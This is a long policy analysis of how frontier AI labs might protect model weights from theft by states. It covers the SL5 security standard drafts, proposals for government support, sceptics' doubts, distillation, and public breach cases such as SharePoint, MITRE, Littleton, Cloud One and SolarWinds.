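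Researchers on the isolated network will still want to store files, review code and message each other, and the lab might install copies of familiar commercial products for them. Flaws in those copies would be much harder to exploit from outside, but a malicious update could still arrive with the software, as a malicious package did in OpenAI's case. RAND's SL5 rule on software sources is meant to address this risk, while the Task Force's first draft concentrates on hardware suppliers and incoming data.

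### The timetable

Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the group, gives three to six months for the same step in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The plan is for labs to prepare the slow parts early and put off the disruptive parts until they need them. Chips are one of the slow parts, because manufacturers have to design security features into them before production.

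Even six months could be a long time for the switch to take. A lab might discover only after training that a model needs this level of protection, and the weights would have weaker defences until the switch was complete.

The timing is also a problem. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who leads the Task Force with the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, spoke of giving labs the option within three years and ideally sooner, and argued that the enormous building effort had to happen within one to two years (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). The draft's later date, 2029, is well beyond that one-to-two-year window. The institute expects that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems can automate AI research, which is when, according to the draft, the weights will most need it. Anthropic's forecast that such automation is plausible by early 2027 would put that point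 before even the earlier of the draft's two dates.

### Problems the authors call unsolved

The draft is candid about its gaps. Three of them could change the whole design:

- Private companies may not be able to vet their staff well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service.
- Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect data that a skilled attacker has prepared in order to corrupt an AI model.
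- Long-distance links may be impossible to secure against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

If the third worry proves correct, sites might have to exchange large amounts of data on disks.

The draft sets no number for the output cap, although the cap is supposed to hold when everything else has failed. It also leaves open whether suitable AI chips will exist in time. In March 2026 the authors noted that the protected mode in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on a security feature in the host computer's main processor, and that commercial suppliers did not claim to resist physical attacks. RAND had raised the objection about physical attacks almost two years earlier. Thiergart also asked in a talk whether a lab could keep running models for users at all under SL5.

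Labs have at least taken part in this work. The draft thanks Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's top security officer. It also says that the people it thanks do not necessarily endorse its contents, so their names show interest in the design but not a commitment to build it.

### The case for government help

Some of what the design needs is hard or impossible for a private company to get. US agencies and their contractors can use encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the commercial ones in the draft. Government vetting can draw on records that an employer cannot see. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information-sharing agreements or new laws to vet staff to a level that matches the threat.

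Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's report, adds an economic argument in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Nevo argues that AI companies will spend too little on security if left alone, because much of the harm from a theft or sabotage would fall on other people. For example, if a foreign state hid a weakness in a model for use in a war, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. A company that spent heavily while its competitors did not would also fall behind them. Anthropic's decision to delay its extremely secure research environments fits this account only partly, since the company gave a safety reason for the delay.

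Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a programme lasting two to three years. The NSA would help examine the labs' software, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, would develop ways to replace insecure parts of it automatically. The Defense or Energy Department would first build small secure data centres that can run models but not train large ones. These would test the technology and could house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training, which would shorten the time the model was exposed before a lab's own SL5 systems were ready. Full-scale centres would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories.

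Nevo argues that preparing these tools does not in itself slow AI development, because nobody has to use them until the need is clear. This makes the proposal easier to accept but postpones the hardest decision. Somebody would have to declare a model valuable enough for SL5 and make its owner accept the disruption, even though competitors might not be doing the same. Nevo leaves open whether governments should require the move, pay for it or rely on volunteers. Under the draft standard, each lab decides for itself which models qualify.

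A wider group of specialists supports parts of this programme. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work across AI security. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, partnerships between government and labs sixth, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. The paper also concludes that labs face state threats beyond what any single company can handle. No item in the top ten concerns isolated networks as such, so the ranking supports RAND's sealed module more directly than the Task Force's air gap.

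The ranking is not independent confirmation. Nevo is a senior author of that paper, RAND's report and the proposal for a sprint, and the draft standard acknowledges Gekker's contribution. Gekker and two co-authors also work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit if governments and labs followed some of the paper's recommendations. A small group of people who have worked together since 2024 produced much of the published case for the second view.

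## The view that no lab can hold out against a top-priority state operation

People who hold the third view agree that enterprise software doesn't belong near model weights, but they doubt that removing it would stop a state that had made the theft one of its few top priorities. Such a state could also recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or, at the extreme, send armed people into the building. RAND warned that investing in defenses against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in defenses against another.

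### Breaches of isolated and secret networks

States have broken into facilities with much stronger defences than most technology companies have. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz kept its control systems off the internet, but the malicious program Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, reached them and damaged the centrifuges. The attackers had to deliver a small program, which is a different task from copying terabytes of model weights out of a lab.

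Intelligence agencies have lost secrets too. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, and a jury later convicted a former CIA programmer of leaking them. The NSA also lost tools, and the makers of the WannaCry ransomware used one of them in an attack that, according to RAND, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Like stolen weights, the tools could not be taken back once they were out. They were small, so an output cap designed for model weights would probably not have stopped them from getting out.

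Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) describes a breach in which hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US labs. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the weights of a leading model also take up several terabytes. A data supplier is a much easier target than an enclave built to protect model weights, but the breach shows that the size of the files alone offers little protection.

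None of these cases is a theft of weights from an isolated network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. (RAND counted leaks of Meta and Mistral models, but those came from people who already had copies.) The safety report also warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

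Sceptics don't find the lack of public cases reassuring, because RAND's national security interviewees said that most top-level state attacks they knew of had stayed secret. RAND added that most state-grade intruders remain inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a count of known operations would understate the danger. But failures can stay secret too, because an agency that can't get into a network has no reason to announce it, and the defenders may also keep quiet. So nobody outside a few governments can say how often OC5 operations succeed.

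States have the people for such operations. RAND cited testimony in which the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and the 1,000 people in an OC5 operation would be under 1 per cent of that number. Money is a tighter limit. The US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a single OC5 operation can cost up to $1 billion over several years.

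### How far apart RAND's experts were

RAND's experts ranged from those who thought the SL3 benchmark sufficient against every attacker to those who claimed that "no system could ever present a significant hurdle" to OC5 operations. RAND did not report how many experts held each view, and it adopted neither.

At SL3 the experts differed over whether the list should be slightly stricter or looser. They gave similar answers about attacks through software flaws and stolen passwords, but their answers varied widely on spying, physical access, the supply chain and whether states have zero-days in bulk. RAND noted that many of these methods are rarely studied in academic research or are used by only a few attackers. Some of the dangers the experts disagreed about most, such as a bribed employee, would largely remain after a lab had built a separate network.

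They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. If it is infeasible, the sceptics' case is stronger, because a state could approach anyone with access.

### What "state-proof" would mean

On an online forum, one participant argued that a lab whose AI had sped up its research tenfold would need "state-proof" security, meaning SL5. Another replied that no security is proof against anything. The first then defined "state-proof" to mean that a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years.

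The sceptic first took "top priority" to mean one of the top three concerns of the Chinese state, on a par with the survival of the regime, and ruled out protecting against it entirely. The other participant explained that it meant one of the year's three highest-priority cyberattacks, roughly OC5. The sceptic accepted that this was a weaker attacker but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in use against it for two years.

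The sceptic's first reason was that RAND's measures did not cover many standard spying techniques. The second was that no company would adopt the strictest measures anyway. In the sceptic's experience of formal security work, organisations told what real assurance required would refuse, choose a much weaker substitute and treat it as equivalent. The first reason is harder to answer than the second. The second is a prediction about how companies behave, and a lab that built an isolated network would prove it wrong.

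Neither participant had data, and the 80 to 90 per cent was a target, not an estimate of what any lab can do. Even a lab that met the target would face a serious risk from repeated attempts. If three states each ran one such operation and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded over the two years would be 27 to 49 per cent (1 − 0.9³ to 1 − 0.8³).

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who led the development of the company's February 2026 safety policy, has made a narrower claim. Writing in a personal capacity, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed programmes within about two years without either pausing AI development, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar, for example by offering models only in very limited settings. The claim applies to labs that keep competing, and leaves open whether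 a lab with more time and fewer customers could succeed. However, it covers state-backed attackers in general, including many weaker than OC5.

### Capability that leaks without the weights

Know-how can leak even if nobody accesses the weights. Toner described a 2023 intrusion in which an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Such secrets may be only a few sentences long, so no output cap would stop them from leaking.

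Rivals can also learn from a model's answers through distillation. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this systematically: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They reached the models through ordinary online interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hid who was asking. In one of the more recent cases, Moonshot used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

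The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. The scale shows that the companies valued the data, but not how much of their progress came from it. Some of the dates are also odd. The list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled by mid-2025 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was probably not the only or even the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and that Chinese researchers are innovative.

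Toner also stressed that distillation can't reproduce a whole model. It mostly generates training data, which lets a rival speed up or skip some stages of development. A stolen weight file gives the thief the finished model, including anything the lab removed from its public version.

Distillation may reduce a state's reason to steal the weights of a public model, since much of the benefit is available through a paid account. Withholding a dangerous model, however, may make it a higher priority for a foreign agency. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos to find out what it could do, because the model was not available to test. Lohn, who works at the same Georgetown centre as Toner, added that labs are more attractive targets because they hold lists of thousands of newly found software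 flaws.

### Plans that assume a theft

If theft is likely, labs and governments could prepare for its consequences. The sceptic in the forum exchange leaned towards this but expected little from it, because companies would first have to accept that their precautions would probably fail. Preparation could include fixing the software flaws that a stolen model might exploit and limiting the computers available to run it. Lohn wants more money for the US bureau that tracks illegal chip exports, which would help limit those computers. But Chinese companies have already smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, so a thief would probably have some computing power.

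Governments could also plan on a shorter lead. In a forum comment, Asher Brass noted that a plan for the rapid arrival of advanced AI asked for SL4 or higher. Brass wrote that labs at only SL4 should expect OC5 attackers to succeed once those attackers made the theft a top priority. That outcome did not fit the plan's assumptions about the number of frontier developers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggested that the US might not need international cooperation if export controls on chips and very strong weight security preserved its lead. If the sceptics are right that no lab can hold out against a top-priority state operation, weight security can't be that strong, and the US would have to keep its lead some other way or seek an agreement.

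A stricter policy would be to avoid training models that nobody can guard. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda whose authors favour an international halt to dangerous AI development, concludes that AI projects "fall far short of state-proof security". Lohn thinks Congress should require assurances that developers can protect their technology before it helps them with energy, finance or regulatory relief.

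A lab can also set such a condition for itself. Anthropic's earlier safety policy implied that the company would pause if its security fell behind its models, but the company replaced that policy in February 2026. The new policy separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company feared falling behind less responsible developers. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, since the declaration could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause. A rule against training models that a lab can't protect is therefore weak if the lab itself decides when the rule applies.

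Others would rely on deterrence. Some assume that states would sabotage a rival's project if it seemed about to give that rival decisive power, and that this threat would discourage a race. Another approach is to threaten punishment for copying. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a White House memorandum of April 2026 promised steps to hold foreign distillers accountable, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Lohn doubted that the bill was strong enough to deter model theft. A government also has to detect a theft and identify the thief before it can punish anyone, which is hard if intruders stay hidden for years.

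Some terms of an international agreement would avoid the problem of theft. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors visiting data centres to count AI chips, which countries could start immediately if they granted access. But to monitor every running copy of a model, they suggest keeping its weights inside a closely watched data centre with strong security. An agreement that relied on this monitoring would need the protection that sceptics think is impossible.

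Strong security could make an international agreement harder to reach. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether tight security is harmful because it restricts what other countries can see. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the sealed modules they propose for storing weights could partly address this by letting a country prove to others where its models are and who can use them.

### What imperfect protection is worth

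Supporters of SL5 can accept much of the sceptics' argument, since RAND's definition already allows that some OC5 operations will succeed. But they dispute the claim that a defence has little value if it sometimes fails.

A lab that can stop OC4 operations forces a state to decide whether stealing the model is worth one of its few top-priority operations. Lohn describes China's motives as mixed, since the government blocks American AI services and promotes domestic chips but is becoming more interested in theft because the newest models are useful for hacking.

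Delay can also be valuable because models age quickly. Lohn estimated in April 2026 that Chinese models were about half a year behind the American leaders. The output cap in RAND's SL4 example would delay a thief by about two years. If the gap stayed at half a year, the stolen model would then be about 18 months behind the thief's own best work. Gekker and colleagues warn that a theft could erase "potentially years" of advantage, but that would require a much larger lead than Lohn describes. A lead that large could develop if AI greatly accelerates research at the leading labs, and a thief would then still want a two-year-old model.

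If a lab and its government detect the theft of a model, they can assume that a rival has it, warn people who might be attacked with it and stop relying on a lead that no longer exists. If they never notice the theft, they may go on taking risks to protect that lead.

Although Karnofsky doubts that a lab can soon stop state attackers, he considers weight security "extremely important" and generally favours measures that reduce risk a little at a time. But he worries that Anthropic's focus on weights, especially on limiting outgoing data, led it to underinvest in routine security improvements that help against many kinds of attack. If a lab expects to lose to the strongest states, whether it should prioritise guarding its weights or improving its other security depends partly on how far ordinary intruders get into its systems.

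## How far intruders got after entering through enterprise software

The best public evidence on how far intruders get comes from outside the AI industry. Since 2023, intruders have got into everyday software or administration systems at a US nuclear weapons agency, a defence research body, a small power company and the Air Force. All four have other systems they guard much more closely. An AI lab would want to know whether the intruders reached those systems, because its own email server and model weights are in roughly the same position. Most of the accounts come from the victims, who have reasons to play a breach down, or from people who spoke anonymously.

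### The SharePoint campaign

Organisations use Microsoft's SharePoint to store and share documents. They can rent it as part of M365, Microsoft's cloud service, or run it on their own servers ("on-premises"). In July 2025, hackers exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in the on-premises version. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that Microsoft traced attacks as early as 7 July to three groups from China and was still investigating other attackers.

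Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025) reported at least 100 victims of the campaign as of 24 July. In August, ProPublica reported hundreds of victims among companies and government agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security.

Hackers who enter hundreds of organisations in a few weeks probably don't choose each one individually. The campaign is therefore near the limit of what Anthropic's current protections are meant to cover, because the company excludes state programmes that specifically target it but apparently not those that attack it along with many other organisations. A lab that ran its own SharePoint server in July 2025 was at risk whether or not anyone in China was interested in its models.

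One of the victims was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Ben Dietderich, the department's press secretary, said the attacks began affecting the department, including the NNSA, on 18 July. He said the department was "minimally impacted due to its widespread use of the ..." and its cybersecurity systems. The department said the attack had affected "a very small number of systems" and that it was restoring all of them.

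A person with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised, and that the hackers had also got into other parts of the department (Bloomberg Law, *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*, 2025). The Washington Post's anonymous sources also said that the intruders had not compromised any classified information, according to CPO Magazine.

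The flaws were in the on-premises version, so a department that kept most of its documents in M365 had few servers that these hackers could enter. This advantage supports the argument that a large supplier should run the software. But the department's praise for the cloud is not evidence that its defences contained the intruders, and the department did not discuss how far an intruder could go from a server it still ran itself.

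The department was also speaking on or before 22 July, within four days of the first attack it had noticed, which is very early for a firm account of a state intrusion. "Not known to have been compromised" is a weaker claim than "not compromised". The department gave a similar reassurance after the earlier SolarWinds breach, when its spokesperson said that the malware was "isolated to business networks only", Security Magazine reported.

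US agencies keep classified information and everyday documents on separate networks. The SharePoint servers were presumably on the everyday networks, which is probably the main reason nobody reported a loss of classified material.

### The Kansas City plant

In October 2025 the trade publication CSO Online reported that foreign hackers had used the SharePoint flaws to breach the Kansas City National Security Campus. The plant, which Honeywell runs for the NNSA, makes roughly 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in US nuclear weapons. An unnamed source told CSO that federal responders, including NSA staff, were at the plant by early August. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* reproduces long extracts from the report.

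Accounts of the breach give different dates. The version on Slashdot and Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers breach Kansas City nuclear weapons facility via Microsoft SharePoint flaws* put it in August, while Eberly's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility* puts it in July. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* applies the Energy Department's July statement to the plant, treating the agency's breach and the plant's as one incident.

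The details best fit a July breach followed by an August response. NSA staff were on site by early August, so an August breach would have had to happen in the first few days of the month. But in July the department named only the agency, not the plant, so there may have been a second breach.

The lesson for a lab depends on when the hackers got in. Microsoft issued its fixes on 19 July. If they got in before then, no update could have stopped them, and even a very diligent lab could have lost a server the same way. If they got in during August, somebody had left a publicly known flaw open for nearly two weeks at one of the most sensitive factories in the country.

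The sources also differ on who was responsible. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for the early attacks, while CSO mentioned Chinese state hackers or Russian cybercriminals as possible intruders at the plant. Both could be right, because when several groups exploit the same flaw, they may break into different victims or the same one. On RAND's scale, criminals would be OC3 and an ordinary state operation would be OC4. If criminals got into a nuclear weapons plant through its document server, getting in took much less skill than one would expect for such a target.

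It is unclear how close the intruders came to production. Eberly writes that they reportedly reached only office IT, but that the breach drew criticism because those systems were so close to the ones that run the machinery. None of these accounts specifies how many computers were involved, how long the intruders stayed or whether they tried to go further. A barrier between the offices and the factory may have stopped them, responders may have removed them before they tried to cross, or they may have wanted only documents.

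### MITRE's research network

MITRE is a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. It is best known to security specialists for ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, so its staff understand intruders better than most. In January 2024, foreign state hackers got in through its remote-access devices, causing its first major incident in 15 years. The hackers had "deep" access for three months, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED* (2024).

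In its closing account, MITRE attributed the intrusion to a Chinese state adversary that used two zero-days in Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access product. The flaws let the intruders bypass MITRE's multi-factor authentication. RAND recommends this control from SL2, but it gives little protection when the flaw is in the product that enforces it.

The intruders entered NERVE, an unclassified network that MITRE used for research, development and prototyping, often with outside partners. From there they moved into its VMware systems, which run many virtual computers on shared machines. MITRE took the network offline after detecting the breach and brought in outside investigators. Industrial Cyber's *MITRE confirms breach on NERVE network, suspected foreign nation-state actor involved* reported in April 2024 that MITRE had found no sign that the intruders had reached its core enterprise network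 or its partners' systems. At that point MITRE was still determining what information might be involved. Its closing statement did not list any, and a federal investigation was continuing.

The division between NERVE, MITRE's research network, and the rest of MITRE seems to have held, which is good evidence for segmentation. But the intruders spent three months in the research network and did not reach the ordinary office network. The same result would be a problem for a lab, because its research network is where people train and study models. OpenAI's researchers also connected to their research systems through a remote-access product in 2024, which OpenAI did not name.

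NERVE held no classified work, and MITRE presumably protected it less heavily than a lab would protect its best model. Still, MITRE is the most like a frontier lab of these victims, with skilled staff, large shared computers and researchers who need remote access to them.

### The Littleton utility

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments serve about 15,000 people in two Massachusetts towns and own no power stations or transmission lines. In November 2023, an FBI agent called the general manager, Nick Lawler, who thought the call was a scam. Lawler told the American Public Power Association that the agent said the utility was on a list of about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese government. China denies any involvement.

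The hackers had come in through a firewall. Lawler told The Register that a contractor had failed to install a fix that had been available for months. The utility later dismissed the contractor.

Investigators dated the entry to February 2023, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* gives a figure of more than 300 days, which is possible only if the count continues past the FBI's call. It probably does, because federal officials asked the utility to leave the flaw unfixed so they could watch the hackers. Lawler agreed but found the request more worrying than anything before it, because any further damage would have come through a flaw the utility had knowingly left open. The hackers were off the network about a week before Christmas.

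There are at least four versions of how far they got:

- Dragos, the security company that investigated, found their activity "close to" the control systems, the computers that operate the grid equipment. It told reporters that they had been collecting data on those systems and were after operating procedures and the layout of the grid. They took no sensitive customer data.
- Lawler said that they had accessed servers, but that nothing related to the substation or engineering was compromised.
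- Miller (2025), in *Patrick Miller Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that they had infiltrated the control systems themselves and stayed there undetected, without disrupting anything.
- MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, which summarises a trade-press article, credits network segmentation with keeping them out of the control network.

Lawler himself described a flat network, in which anyone with an administrator's credentials could reach everything, which is hard to reconcile with the credit given to segmentation. Dragos also found office and control traffic mixed on the same network. The network may have been segmented in places, but the utility evidently did not trust that segmentation afterwards, because it rebuilt the network from scratch with federal help and isolated the key parts from each other. Government testers then spent three weeks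 attacking the new network and found that its defences worked.

Dragos's account seems the most reliable because its staff had sensors on the network, and it is compatible with some of the others. A utility can keep documents about its control systems on an ordinary office server, and a hacker who copies them learns a lot about the grid without entering the control systems themselves. But Dragos sells those sensors and told the story in a marketing case study. It also admitted that it could not share much of what it knew while law enforcement operations continued.

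The hackers may have chosen not to cause disruption, so its absence doesn't show that anything stopped them. US agencies say Volt Typhoon wants lasting access that it could use to cause damage in a crisis, which gives it a strong reason to stay quiet until then. If the network was as flat as Lawler said, the hackers' restraint probably protected the grid more than any barrier did. A state that wanted model weights would not have this reason to hold back.

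By Lawler's account, the utility learned of the intrusion from the FBI. It had started installing Dragos's sensors in August 2023, and they helped it see where the hackers had been. A small utility can't be blamed much for not finding the hackers on its own. A frontier lab would have a far larger security team, although it also relies on monitoring for more of its protection.

### The Air Force's cloud platform

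The closest recent case came to light in late November 2026. Three people told Reuters that hackers had breached Cloud One, a US Air Force platform that combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). The platform runs scores of military applications, including systems for air defence data, munitions records and pay. Two of the three people said the breach was discovered within the previous month or so, during upgrade work.

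One source said that the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, where administrators manage everything on the platform. In theory, that access would let them check the condition of aircraft or track spare parts, but it was unclear whether they had done so. Reuters could not determine what the flaw was, who the hackers were, how far the breach extended or whether anyone had stolen data.

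The Associated Press published a much less alarming account the next day, based on one unnamed person. In Newsday's *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), this person calls the breach a minor nuisance that did not affect mission-critical or classified systems, and says the Pentagon has dealt with the threat. The person dates the intrusion to early 2026, which would be at least half a year before anybody noticed it, if Reuters is right about when the Air Force discovered it.

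"Minor nuisance" is hard to reconcile with the response. According to Reuters's sources, the Air Force paused the transfer of more applications to Cloud One, blocked updates to those already there and took administrator rights away from some users. Investigators called in Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and the Associated Press's source said two White House councils were involved in the investigation. Officials may have been acting out of caution before they knew the extent of the damage. But blocking updates left staff unable to apply fixes just as companies across the industry were disclosing serious new flaws.

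In 2023 Cloud One's leaders reported a "100% success rate" against a "staggering" number of attempts to get in. That rate can include only the attempts that defenders notice.

In another breach the same week, hackers got into an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public information, Backus and Miller (2026) reported in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*. An unnamed source said that no classified information was affected. It was unclear how the hackers got in, so the case isn't evidence for or against enterprise software.

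### The cases side by side

| | Nuclear agency and Kansas City plant, 2025 | MITRE, 2024 | Littleton utility, 2023 | Air Force Cloud One, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | On-premises SharePoint | Ivanti remote-access product | Firewall without a current fix | Unidentified software flaw |
| Who | Chinese groups; for the plant, possibly Russian criminals | Chinese state | Volt Typhoon, linked to the Chinese state | Unknown |
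| Time inside | Not public | About three months | About ten months, the last under federal watch | Unknown; possibly over half a year |
| Reached | A "very small number" of systems; office IT at the plant | Research network and its virtual machines | Servers, and data about the control systems | Control plane, according to one source |
| Reportedly not reached | Classified data; production systems | Core enterprise network; partners' systems | Sensitive customer data; accounts of the control systems conflict | Classified and mission-critical systems |
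| What limited or ended it | Few on-premises servers; restoration of affected systems | Separate networks; MITRE took the research network offline | FBI warning, then a rebuilt network | Discovery during an upgrade; restrictions on access |
| Still undisclosed | Number of systems, length of stay, any attempt to reach production | What information the hackers took | Much of the investigation | Hackers, flaw, scope and any theft |

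There is no public report that the intruders took classified information in any of these cases. Only the victims and their investigators could know for certain, and if an intruder had reached a classified system, the government would probably classify that fact.

Public cases are also a biased sample because the intruders skilled enough to reach the most valuable systems may be the best at hiding. The CyberWire reported that Rob Lee, chief executive of Dragos, said Volt Typhoon was still embedding itself in US infrastructure and that some of its intrusions would never be discovered. US officials have said any count of the group's victims is probably too low.

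Even a known breach can leave investigators little evidence. After hackers attacked a Polish heat and power plant, the national response team had so few logs that its investigation "relied on the development and testing of hypotheses", as quoted in Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*.

Uneven disclosure could make deep intrusions look much rarer than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 intrusions reach the systems the victim guards most closely, and that the public hears about one in ten of those but half of the others. The public record would then contain four deep intrusions and 30 shallow ones. A reader would conclude that about 12 per cent go deep, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

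There is also some bias in the opposite direction, because victims seldom publicise an intruder they removed within an hour. It is unclear which bias is larger, and the four cases can't support an estimate of how often intruders get through.

### What carries over to a lab

The government cases give some support to the second view, that the weights belong on a network enterprise software can't reach. If classified information did stay safe in these breaches, the most likely reason is that it was already stored elsewhere. Agencies had separated it long before anyone found the flaw, and the separation didn't depend on a security team noticing the hackers in time. The support is limited because none of the accounts describes intruders trying and failing to get into a classified network.

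A lab can't assume the same protection for its weights unless it has built the same kind of separation. Weapon designs can stay on a closed network that only cleared staff use. Weights are in constant use, so the machines that hold them need connections that a classified network would not have, even if those machines sit behind a narrow interface.

People who favour hardened commercial products can fairly reply that none of these victims is known to have had anything like Anthropic's ten controls around the systems the intruders entered, and Littleton's flat network certainly did not. The cases are therefore a poor test of how well such controls would protect model weights, but a better test of the assumption behind them that intruders will sometimes get into the products outside the protected area and may stay there for months.

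The length of those stays affects how much protection an output cap gives. A cap of 1 megabit per second would let out about 3.2 terabytes in 300 days, more than an entire two-terabyte model, and nearly one terabyte over the three months of the MITRE intrusion. RAND's SL4 example, about 100 gigabytes a year for the same model, would allow only about 82 gigabytes in 300 days, which is 4 per cent of the full file or about 40 per cent of a copy shrunk to a tenth of the size. These figures assume that a thief has already reached the machines holding the weights and can use the entire allowance, which legitimate traffic would normally share. Even so, a lab should probably base its cap on how long intruders have gone unnoticed in past breaches rather than on how quickly it hopes to catch them.

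Intruders can also do harm from the office network without touching the guarded systems. At Littleton they sought procedures and layouts that would help them decide where to strike later. The equivalents at a lab are network diagrams, lists of the people who can approve access to weights, and notes on how the storage works. Staff may well keep these in ordinary documents on a server like the ones that failed in July 2025. If a lab moves its weights to a separate network but leaves the plans for that network on SharePoint, it makes the next attempt easier.

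Cloud One bears most directly on labs that rent their computers, though its facts are the least certain. Anthropic relies on its cloud provider's policy tools to stop anyone from copying weights to storage outside its perimeter. An intruder in a control plane would be in the layer where administrators set such rules, so this protection depends heavily on the security of the company that runs that layer.

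## Whether identity and cloud suppliers can be trusted as a boundary

People who hold the first view accept this dependence because they expect a large supplier to defend its systems better than a lab could. Their approach moves much of the risk to the supplier, so the safety of the weights depends partly on what happens when somebody breaches the supplier.

Whether a supplier can be trusted matters most at sign-in, because one identity provider may verify an employee's identity for both email and systems near the weights. In 2024, OpenAI's research machines relied on Microsoft's Entra ID, which many companies also use for email and documents. An intruder who can make the provider confirm a false identity may get past controls that would have stopped someone with only a stolen password.

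Official reports and the companies' own statements describe several breaches since 2020 in which intruders went through a supplier to reach its customers.

### Software and the people who maintain it

SolarWinds sold Orion, software that organisations used to monitor their networks and manage the devices on them. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service was inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. In February 2020 it began hiding malicious code in Orion's updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. Customers who installed these updates, as they were supposed to, let the hackers into their own networks. The dates come from *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

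SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a malicious update and that the hackers went on to compromise fewer than 100, or less than one in 180. That low rate is not reassuring for a frontier lab, because the hackers picked customers with high intelligence value, and a lab would probably be among them today.

Anne Neuberger, then the top White House cybersecurity official, said that the hackers had complete access to files and email at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*). Her count is slightly higher than SolarWinds's own estimate, perhaps because the hackers also used other ways in.

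The malware reached the business networks of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, as a spokesperson confirmed in The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack*. The department said in its *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) that the malware went no further, but it made that statement only five days after the first federal order about the breach, while the investigation was still going on. It may also be hard to be certain later. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) highlighted that six agencies told the GAO they lacked the records to work out what had happened on their networks.

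An outside security firm found the campaign in November 2020, nearly two years after the first known entry into SolarWinds. A lab that had bought Orion would have been relying on SolarWinds to notice a state operation inside SolarWinds' own development process, which it failed to do.

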